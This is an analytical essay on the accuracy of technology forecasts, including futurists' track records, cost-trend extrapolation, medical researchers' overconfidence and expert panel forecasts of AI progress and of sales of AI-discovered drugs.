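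Whether a forecast is scored as right can depend on how the scorer interprets it. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner." People were in orbit twelve years later, but scorers marked the prediction as wrong, and a reader objected in the comments on Karnofsky (2022), *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Heinlein was right if "space travel" means a few astronauts, but wrong if it means ordinary passengers.

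The samples are also selective. Mullins's team could verify only 57% of the forecasts that were specific enough to assess, and the 2012 extension verified about half. Events that never happened probably leave fewer records than those that did, so failures may be more common among the unverified forecasts. The selection is more obvious in a study by ECRI, an organisation that evaluates medical technology. According to the trade magazine 24x7, ECRI found that 75% of its early predictions were still sound when the technologies reached routine care, but the sample included only technologies that got that far. About 93% of the drug programmes that enter Phase 1 never win approval, and forecasters have to make predictions about those too.

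### A more favourable reading

The objections show that the scores are unreliable, but they don't show that the forecasters were bad. Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, thought people had become too pessimistic about long-range forecasting. He asked Arb Research, a small research group, to score the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for having been right, which avoids one kind of selection bias. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction.

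About half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions came true, as did about 35% of Heinlein's. Most were for 30 or more years ahead. Karnofsky calls this record "fine". Some of Asimov's correct predictions were detailed and not obvious at the time. None of the three seems to have put much work into forecasting, so someone who studied the evidence and compared arguments should do better. Karnofsky had a reason to prefer a favorable conclusion, because he wanted readers to take forecasts about advanced AI seriously, but he published the predictions for others to check.

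His argument depends on how likely the predictions were to begin with. A writer who is right half the time has shown a lot of knowledge if only one in five equally specific ideas about future technology comes true, but none if half of them do. Nobody has measured that base rate. Kott and Perconti mention one older study in which the comparison is easier. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care over the next thirty years and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. They were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something, although 18 predictions is a small sample.

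Sceptics may not have a better record. *Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on its author's impressions from reading old predictions rather than a count, argues that respectable opinion almost always greatly underestimates what will become technically possible. In its account, futurists were much better at judging feasibility, but often too optimistic about dates and poor at foreseeing social consequences. This fits the finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. It also fits Francis Collins's experience with cheap genome sequencing, which arrived early but changed medical care late.

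The favourable reading is persuasive about the general direction of technology. Kott and Perconti judged that 72 of the 81 forecasts they assessed pointed to areas where research had advanced and was still active, which is useful for deciding what to fund. But research can stay active for decades without producing anything that works, so this measure doesn't help predict when a technology will arrive.

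More data would settle some of these questions, and scoring old predictions is becoming easier. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used OpenAI's o1 model to find and score Asimov's predictions in a newspaper article. The model gave the same score as Arb in seven of the ten cases Spicer could compare. Much stronger models now exist, but they can't recover a probability that the forecaster never gave.

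### How far ahead a cost trend can be extended

Prices avoid many of these problems because a judge doesn't have to interpret them. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For various past dates, they extended each trend using only the previous five yearly changes, then compared the result with actual later costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

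In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended up. A forecaster who estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years into the future makes an error with variance

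σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over τ years, and the second from uncertainty about the drift. An average of m changes has a variance of σ²/m. Extending it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ², so the second term grows faster than the first. With ten years of data, uncertainty about the drift accounts for a third of the variance at five years, half at ten and 60% at fifteen.

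A σ of 0.1 is typical of a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year, according to the line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to their data. With that σ and m = 10, the variance at ten years is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2, so the standard deviation is about 0.45. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, or 0.88 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of e^0.88, or about 2.4. If the forecast cost is $100, the band runs from about $42 to $240.

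The real errors were larger than this model predicts. The squared errors were about twice as big, which Farmer and Lafond attribute to shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next. They added a parameter for this, θ, and found that 0.63 fitted the errors well. In the variance formula, the part in brackets then becomes

[−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

A forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same few years of data, which widens the band for a separate reason. The table shows the factor by which the cost could be above or below the forecast:

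| Horizon | Basic model, σ known | Basic model, σ estimated from ten changes | Shocks carry over, σ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 years | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 15 years | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

These bands are wide even though they are for technologies that improve fairly steadily. At 10% improvement a year, a factor of 2.4 is almost nine years of progress. Even a forecaster with a good trend could therefore be wrong by many years about when a technology will reach a particular price.

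DNA sequencing, the series closest to drug research, was the most erratic of the 53. Its cost fell by more than half in an average year, but σ was 0.83. From its 12 yearly changes, the basic model would forecast a roughly 67-fold fall over the next five years, with a 95% band extending a factor of about 76 in either direction, just wide enough to include no improvement at all. Collins's prediction of a $1,000 genome succeeded partly because his 2030 deadline allowed so much time.

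Farmer and Lafond's test is also easier than real forecasting because they used each technology's whole history to decide whether it was improving, and dropped the 13 that failed this check. A forecaster in the past would not have known which ones to drop. One of the 13 is nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. For several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

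Adding production data doesn't solve the problem. An experience curve predicts cost from the total number of units made so far instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so averaging the two forecasts removes little of the error.

### Computing trends and drug approvals

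AI drug discovery combines computing, which people have forecast fairly well, with medicine, which belongs to a group of technologies they have forecast badly. In Albright's study, about 80% of forecasts about computing and information were right, compared with 50% or less for other technologies. In Kott and Perconti's study, the figures were about 87% and 65%. If a prediction about AI-discovered drugs needs a correct forecast of each kind, and the two are independent, it would come true at most 40% of the time at Albright's rates and 57% at Kott and Perconti's. These figures are only illustrations, because the studies used such different lists and rules, but a prediction that needs both forecasts will fail if the medical one is wrong, even if the computing one is right.

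Extrapolation is hard to apply to AI-discovered drugs because the random-walk model uses the logarithm of a quantity measured every year. The number of these drugs with full FDA approval has been zero every year so far, and zero has no logarithm. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in 2027 and people accept it as AI-discovered, there will be one usable data point, but estimating the drift and σ requires at least several yearly changes.

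Approvals of all new drugs have a longer history, but each year's number depends on what companies chose to test about a decade earlier and on what regulators accept. It also doesn't show how much AI contributed. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolation works only as long as the forces behind a trend stay roughly the same. Eroom's law, for example, stopped holding around 2010.

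Forecasters can extrapolate some inputs, such as the cost of computing or the time needed to design a molecule. Predictive validity would be much more informative, but nobody has measured it every year, so forecasters have no trend to extend and must rely on expert judgement for that part of the problem.

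## How experts' forecasts in medicine and AI turned out

Expert judgement is easiest to evaluate when experts gave probabilities or dates in advance and someone later recorded the outcome. Few of the older technology forecasts meet that standard, but several recent ones in medicine and AI do.

### Laboratory findings and clinical trials

Jonathan Kimmelman of McGill University leads a group that studies how well medical researchers predict results in their own field. For *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), the group collected 773 forecasts from cancer researchers about five attempts to repeat earlier laboratory studies. About half the forecasts were about whether the repeat would find a statistically significant effect, and the rest were about the size of the effect.

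All five attempts failed to reproduce the original results on both measures. The Brier score for an event that doesn't happen is p², so the square root of the average score gives a rough idea of the probability people had given:

| What people forecast | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Typical probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical significance | 389 | 0.55 | 74% |
| Size of the effect | 384 | 0.26 | 51% |

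The cancer researchers did about as well on effect size as someone who always answered 50%, and much worse on significance. Specialised knowledge didn't seem to help, since the "identified" experts averaged 0.44 over both kinds of question and the general group 0.38.

The hundreds of forecasts concerned only five studies. If each repeat study had a 74% chance of success and the five were independent, all five would fail about once in 800 times. The researchers were therefore almost certainly too confident, unless some shared feature of the repeat studies made them all fail. Companies often choose drug targets based on laboratory findings like these, so the same overconfidence can affect forecasts about drugs.

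Kimmelman's group also asked principal investigators, the scientists who lead clinical trials, how likely their own trials were to achieve their main goal, recruit enough patients and close on time. The survey began in 2013, and by June 2019 the group knew all three outcomes for 104 trials. According to *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), the investigators were too optimistic about all three. They may have been even more overoptimistic about achieving the main goal than this sample indicates, because trials with good results may report sooner and so be overrepresented.

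The expected results dates for the late-stage AI-discovered drugs GB-0895 and rentosertib come from the companies running the trials, and people who run trials tend to be optimistic about recruitment and closing dates. A forecaster should probably allow for both trials finishing late.

Medical forecasts can be well calibrated when forecasters have made many similar ones before. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, oncologists estimated how long 102 patients with incurable cancer would live. For each patient they gave a median and an 80% interval, bounded by the survival times they expected for the worst-off and best-off 10% of similar patients. Half the patients lived at least as long as their estimated median. Ten per cent died before their interval began and 17% outlived it, so 73% fell within it, close to the intended 80%.

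These forecasts were still imprecise. Survival ranged from two weeks to 38 months, and the correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.60. The oncologists knew roughly how uncertain their forecasts were, probably because they had seen how long many earlier patients lived, but nobody has comparable experience with AI-discovered drugs.

### The COVID-19 vaccine

Forecasts of when the first COVID-19 vaccine would arrive were, if anything, too cautious. More than 1,000 virus researchers answered a survey in May 2020, and most thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months, by November 2021. *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, which reported the survey, remarked that this had seemed "very optimistic". In July 2020, *Exploring the acceptability of controlled human infection with SARSCoV2* also put the most realistic estimates at 18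 months, although vaccines normally took over ten years.

Past timetables suggested that a COVID-19 vaccine would arrive much later than it did. *A Revisit to the Research Updates of Drugs, Vaccines, and Bioinformatics Approaches* cites a New York Times estimate of 2036 for a vaccine that went through all the usual stages. *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine* reported projections of early 2021, and noted that even the accelerated Ebola vaccine had taken five years. The FDA issued its first emergency authorisation for a COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, according to *An analysis of the waning effect of COVID-19 vaccinations*.

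| Basis of the forecast | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Usual stages of development | 2036 |
| Ebola vaccine, counting from January 2020 | 2025 |
| Survey of virus researchers | By November 2021 |
| Most hopeful projections | Early 2021 |
| Actual emergency authorisation | 11 December 2020 |

The choice between emergency authorisation and full approval matters less here than the choice of outcome does for the "first AI drug". Full FDA approval came in August 2021, eight months after the emergency authorisation but within the 18 months that most respondents expected. The survey reported only what people thought "likely", so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

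The same researchers were better at judging how fast a huge effort might move than at predicting which existing treatments would work. They rated remdesivir and antibodies from recovered patients as the most promising, and didn't expect steroids such as dexamethasone to be important. Weeks later, a large British trial showed that dexamethasone reduced deaths among severely ill patients.

Several conditions made the vaccine exceptional. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and developers already had several ways of turning a sequence into a vaccine, as *Expedited COVID-19 vaccine trials* describes. Governments took on much of the financial risk. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, was a partnership with private companies, according to *Development and implementation of a potential coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) vaccine*. Regulators changed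 how trials worked, and the virus spread so quickly that researchers could compare vaccine and placebo groups within months.

There were also more than 160 candidates. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98¹⁶⁰, or about 96%. They weren't independent, because many aimed at the same viral protein, but that protein turned out to be a good target. Most diseases for which companies are developing AI-discovered drugs have none of these advantages.

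### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 participants, who were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people who had been very accurate in earlier tournaments. By September 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how both groups did.

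AI improved faster than either group expected. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems reached by mid-2025:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
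| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' numbers imply at most a 2.3% chance that all four results would happen, because that chance can't be higher than the lowest number in the column. If the results were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 32,000, but they aren't, because a better language model is likely to improve on every test. The superforecasters were therefore either very unlucky or too pessimistic about AI, and the second is more plausible. For the experts the limit is 8.6%, which is weaker evidence that they were too pessimistic.

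By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

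The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Optimism about their own field may partly explain why their AI forecasts were better. Drug development resembles carbon capture in that both need expensive physical projects that take years to build or run.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. According to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that changed slowly. A no-change rule would also have been right so far about full FDA approvals of AI-discovered drugs, since there have been none. But it would fail in the year people most want to predict,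 when the first approval comes.

The institute also found essentially no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks to humanity. Short-term accuracy may therefore not help in deciding whose forecast for fifteen years ahead to trust.

Later results show the same tendency to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. In 2025, the median expert on the institute's LEAP panel expected AI to reach 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days. The best system had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and AI passed that score a year early.

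Forecasters did better on the economic effects of AI. Most expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd finds they were right. A forecaster who correctly predicted FrontierMath scores but assumed the economy would change equally fast would have been wrong about the economy.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025, when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked the LEAP panel how likely AI was to solve one of the others or substantially help to solve it:

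| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

Experts who gave low probabilities often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one Millennium problem in 25 years. Some thought that AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts these problems seemed to need. A mathematician on the panel noted that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted teenager an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Experts who gave high probabilities replied that mathematics has a clear structure and that its answers can be verified.

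AI solved the first of the remaining problems about a year later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, proves that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The company's internal model worked in groups of agents, and the successful group, with about 10,000 running at once, found the argument 88 hours after the effort began. Another model then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

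On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors.

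According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a much later median date, about 2054, for AI to solve a problem of this kind. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035 as of June 2026, much closer to the LEAP panel's view. However, only 17 people had answered, and the question required AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

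The LEAP question also has a strict resolution criterion. The answer is "no" unless there is a credible report from the Clay Institute by the deadline that someone has found a solution. The superforecaster Dan Mayland explains the institute's rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. If the panel's organisers apply these rules, no proof from 2026 can count before late 2028.

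Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert's 10% for 2027 will probably get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. If the 2030 question resolves as "yes", the median expert's 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. A "yes" isn't certain either, because the Clay Institute took more than seven years after publication to award its only prize so far.

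### Why one early event doesn't prove miscalibration

If the proofs count and the event to which the median expert gave 20% has happened, that is some evidence that the forecast was miscalibrated, but it isn't enough to show it, since one in five such events should happen. If a critic believes that events to which these experts give 20% really happen 60% of the time, the outcome is three times as likely under the critic's view as under perfect calibration. Someone who thought both views equally plausible beforehand should now give the critic's view 75%, and someone who had given it 20% should now give it 43%.

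The early date makes the forecast look worse, because the median expert gave it only a 10% chance even by the end of 2027. But people are discussing this forecast because the outcome was surprising. If a panel correctly gives a 10% chance to each of twenty independent events, there is an 88% chance that at least one will happen. A fair test would include all the panel's forecasts, even those with unremarkable outcomes. It would also score each panelist separately, because a quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance for 2030.

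A better reason to suspect a bias is that so many errors have been in the same direction. Forecasters underestimated AI on all four results in the 2022 tournament, on FrontierMath and on the Millennium problems. These errors aren't fully independent, since most involve mathematics and all depend on the same general progress in AI. Still, different groups made them in different years, so bad luck on one question can't explain them all. They are good evidence that forecasters have been too slow to expect new AI capabilities, especially in mathematics, but weak evidence about forecasts of medical outcomes.

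### How far success in mathematics carries over to biology

Demis Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, has made forecasts about both AI and medicine. In January 2025 he said that DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem and that the result would come within a year or a year and a half. The first solution came after about 20 months, slightly later than he predicted, and from OpenAI rather than DeepMind. The date he gave for Isomorphic's first clinical trial has already slipped by a year. One person's record proves little, but he had excellent information about both projects.

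Checking a proof takes little effort, so AI systems can try a large number of ideas. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a proof checker would be a test whose results have a correlation close to 1 with the truth, because an argument that passes is correct. More searching then produces more results, whereas with a poor drug test it achieves almost nothing. Ten thousand AI agents could propose a huge number of drug targets in 88 hours, but nobody could test them all in patients.

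Even a perfect proof checker is useful only if it checks the right statement, so the Lean and Mathlib communities separately confirmed that Alpöge's code proved the standard version of the Riemann hypothesis. Choosing the right thing to measure is harder in medicine. A cancer drug can shrink tumours, which is easy to measure, without helping patients live longer.

The best argument that success in mathematics will carry over to drug discovery is the range of earlier work the Riemann proof uses. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A system that can combine so many results might also find connections between scattered biological studies and choose better drug targets. Choosing targets is the weakest part of current drug discovery, and there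 is no obvious reason such an ability should work only in mathematics.

However, theorems are much more reliable than laboratory findings. A mathematical argument can combine hundreds of published theorems because each has a proof. If an argument about a disease depends on ten findings, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. All five cancer studies in Kimmelman's survey failed to reproduce, and specialists couldn't tell in advance that they would. AI might be better at spotting weak studies, but researchers would still need new experiments to confirm its judgement.

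The carry-over should therefore be greater for designing molecules than for predicting which of them will help patients. Mayland compares AI to a battery because its capabilities build up faster than people can use them. He used the comparison to explain why he expects self-driving taxis to spread slowly, but it fits medicines even better.

Early progress in AI would still bring later medical results forward. Suppose a forecaster expected a system that could reliably choose good targets to arrive in 2035, but it arrived in 2027. If laboratory work then took one year and clinical development took ten, the present median, the first approval would move from 2046 to 2038. That would change a fifteen-year forecast made today, but not a five-year or ten-year one.

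## What experts expect now, and why their ranges are wide

The most detailed current forecasts about AI-discovered drugs come from LEAP, the panel whose median expert gave AI a 20% chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The panel's numerical forecasts about drugs show how uncertain the experts are and some of the reasons why.

### The panel and its drug question

LEAP panelists answer five or six questions roughly every month. According to Murphy and colleagues, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy under scoring rules that reward people for reporting what they really believe. The median expert spent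 44 minutes on each survey.

Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. The researchers gave underrepresented groups more weight to correct for this, and the results hardly changed. But weighting can't correct for a lack of medical knowledge. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers August and September 2025, lists its 277 expert respondents as 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. Some of them may know the drug industry well, but the institute did not recruit them for that.

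The drug question asked what share of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs, and products derived from them, in 2027, 2030 and 2040. "Recently approved" means approved in that year or the year before. Each panelist gave three numbers for each date: a median, a low figure with a 25% chance that the true share would be below it, and a high figure with a 25% chance that it would be above. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each expert's numbers and combined the curves into one pooled forecast:

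| Year | Pooled median | Middle half of the pooled forecast | Variance from experts' own uncertainty | Variance from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5% | 1.1% to 6.8% | 41% | 59% |
| 2030 | 6% | 2.4% to 15.7% | 41% | 59% |
| 2040 | 22.8% | 8.4% to 53.8% | 48% | 52% |

Each range covers only the middle half of the probability, so the true share has a 50% chance of falling outside it. The 80% intervals people often use would be wider. In percentage points, the 2040 range is eight times as wide as the 2027 range. But the top of the range is about six times the bottom in all three years, so in relative terms the experts were no more precise about two years ahead than about fifteen. That is surprising, because every drug companies can sell in 2027 was already in trials when the experts answered.

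The last two columns come from a standard rule for splitting variance:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose one expert expects a share of 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and another expects 40%, with a standard deviation of 20. Their variances average (100 + 400) / 2 = 250. Each mean is 15 points from the overall mean of 25%, so the disagreement between the experts adds 15² = 225. The total variance is 475, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for 53% of it on average.

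Discussion among the experts could therefore remove only part of the uncertainty. If they all agreed on the average forecast for 2040 but each stayed as unsure as before, the standard deviation would fall to 69% (√0.48) of its present size.

Murphy and colleagues also warn that pooling well-calibrated forecasts in this way gives a miscalibrated result, which is usually too wide. But individual experts are often overconfident, as Kimmelman found in studies of medical researchers, and in that case the extra width helps.

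For 2040, the median expert forecast 25%, the median member of the public 15% and the median superforecaster 45%. Drug discovery was the only subject on which superforecasters expected more from AI than the experts did. This may be because the superforecasters read the rules closely and noticed that a drug might count even if AI played only a small part.

### Which drugs would count

Under the resolution criterion, the institute's staff go through the FDA's list of new drugs and look for company reports that mention "at least one significant use of AI techniques as we defined above." The question as printed in the paper's appendix contains no such definition, but the results section gives one: significant use of AI in processes that "would likely not have occurred without post-2022 AI capabilities." If the staff can't decide, at least five outside specialists vote.

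Zasocitinib could pass the first test, since machine learning helped Nimbus choose among compounds, but it should fail the second, because Nimbus found the molecule in 2020. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so about 100 would be eligible in 2027, each with an average of 1% of the sales. Zasocitinib would have at most nine months of sales that year, and new drugs usually sell slowly at first. Even so, counting it could move the answer from zero to somewhere near the median expert's 1.6%.

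If the FDA approves zasocitinib in 2027, it won't count toward the 2030 figure under either definition, because only drugs approved in 2029 and 2030 are eligible. A molecule designed with 2023 tools would have entered Phase 1 in about 2024 at the earliest and, at the median pace, would be approved in 2034. The median expert's forecast of 5% for 2030 therefore makes sense mainly if many experts used a loose definition or expected much faster trials.

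Panelists' comments suggest that many used a loose definition. Most of those with high forecasts interpreted "AI-discovered" broadly, and one assumed that earlier machine learning would count. A panelist with a low forecast asked whether random forests, a much older machine-learning method, were AI. Some of the disagreement in the table therefore comes from differing definitions, but the published figures don't show how much.

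Measuring sales instead of approvals adds more uncertainty. If one of 100 eligible drugs was discovered by AI and sells 20 times as much as each of the others, its share of sales is 20 / 119, or 17%. That one drug could push the 2030 figure above the middle half of the experts' forecasts, even if AI contributed nothing to the other 99.

At least one forecast probably rests on a misreading. A panelist reasoned that 9% of drugs entering trials are AI-discovered and that trials take ten years, so AI-discovered drugs should make up slightly more than 9% of approvals ten years later. The background notes included a figure of 9.3%, but it was the share of about 160 AI drug programmes that had reached trials, not the share of all drugs in trials that came from AI.

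### A misreported question and a newer survey

Critics found a more serious wording problem in another LEAP question, about the speed of AI progress in general. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI independently develops new cures for cancer. But it had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description when they looked back in 2030. The pseudonymous blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that this percentage is different from the probability of rapid progress.

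An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance and think that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would if it didn't. This expert would then expect 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). Someone who reported 36% as the expert's probability of rapid progress would overstate it by more than half. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody can recover the true probabilities from the answers.

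The institute corrected the paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. The institute defended asking about the panel's later judgement, because that can be scored, and argued that the error did not affect its main findings. The drug question doesn't have this problem because it asks about sales directly.

The drug forecasts are now more than a year old. The highlights of a survey from April and May 2026, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), don't update them. They do show that experts and superforecasters had come to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040, and that superforecasters had raised their expectations more. The survey came before AI solved the first Millennium problem in September. If the institute repeated the drug question today, the 2040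 forecast would probably rise, while the 2027 forecast should hardly change.

### The claims of Hassabis and Amodei

Some leaders of AI companies expect far more than the panel does. In a CBS interview in April 2025, Demis Hassabis said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease" with AI's help. Asked whether he meant the end of disease, he said it was within reach, maybe within the next decade or so. He also thought AI might cut the time to design a drug from years to months or even weeks.

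Much work remains after a drug is designed, as Hassabis's own company, Isomorphic Labs, illustrates. Even if its delayed first trial begins in January 2027 and the drug advances at the median pace, approval would come in early 2037, past the decade he mentioned, and would cover only one drug for one disease.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a more detailed argument in his 2024 essay Machines of Loving Grace. He expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Those five to ten years start only once AI is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can run as millions of copies and can direct laboratory work.

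Amodei observes that a small number of broad techniques, such as gene editing and cheap sequencing, account for much of the progress in biology. Small groups of researchers often invented them, and some could have come years earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, for example, long before anyone used it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent holds discovery back, and that a vast supply could speed up such inventions tenfold or more. He accepts that experiments and trials take time, but thinks that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly, and that a trial can confirm a large effect faster.

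The last point is partly right. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But researchers would still have to wait for a slow disease to progress. The argument about techniques is weaker as a forecast of medicines. Sequencing improved enormously during the decades of Eroom's law, so a tenfold increase in such inventions would not necessarily produce ten times as many cures. Amodei could reply that those tools needed people to interpret the results and that AI would do that too, but nobody has tested this yet.

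His forecast is also hard to date. In January 2025 he expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, which would put the medical results five to ten years later, between about 2031 and 2037. AI has clearly reached that level in parts of mathematics, so people could already disagree about whether the five to ten years have begun.

### The sceptics' reasons

Panelists who gave low forecasts mostly cited the length of trials and the ordinary Phase 2 results of early AI-discovered drugs. The IQVIA Institute's comparison, which is newer than the survey, slightly strengthens the Phase 2 argument.

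Another panelist said that when everything else speeds up, the slowest step matters more. If global shipping grew dramatically, for example, congestion in the Suez Canal would become much more costly. In drug development, the slowest step is clinical testing. The panelist suspected that the economy contains thousands of such bottlenecks, most of which people will notice only when the work around them gets faster.

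At a National Academies event, Alexandra Snyder, head of research and development at Generate Biomedicines, described a drug's chance of success as the chances of having the right target, the right medicine for that target and the right patients, multiplied together. Her company concentrates on the medicine. Suppose each of the three has a 41% chance of being right, which gives roughly the industry's success rate of 6.7%. A perfect method for designing the medicine would raise that rate to 0.41 × 1 × 0.41, or 17%, which is a large improvement, but five out of six candidates would still fail.

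Some doubt that companies will change quickly. One panelist thought it would take at least a decade for new methods to fully change biomedical research, because much of the industry is slow to adopt them. New India Abroad's *AI reshapes drug R&D, but limits remain* reports that industry leaders at a Boston meeting in April 2026 said AI was already improving speed, cost and execution but had not transformed how companies discover medicines. They were describing the present, and AI can improve quickly. In mathematics, it went from Olympiad problems to Millennium problems in little more than a year.

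Forecasters who gave low estimates also said that AI might mainly produce treatments for rare diseases. These drugs could help many people who have no treatment now but add little to total sales. This is a reason to expect a low answer to LEAP's question, but not to expect little medical benefit.

### Which reasons justify a wide range

Unknown bottlenecks are a good reason for caution about forecasts for 2040. IBM and PwC failed to see how little trials would benefit from faster computing, and today's forecasters could be making a similar mistake about a different step. Unknown bottlenecks are a much weaker reason for caution about 2027, because the relevant drugs have already passed through most of the pipeline and the remaining steps are familiar.

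Uncertainty about general AI progress widens the range less than experts' disagreement about it suggests, because very capable AI would have to arrive in the next few years to do much for drugs approved in 2039 and 2040. One panelist expected superintelligent AI to have almost completely automated drug discovery by 2040, while others expected steady improvement from ordinary tools. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it does arrive, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would do so by 2039. At the present pace, drugs approved in 2039 and 2040 must enter Phase 1 by about 2030, or by 2034 if trials take half as long.

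The same survey gives a reason to allow for an early arrival. Experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

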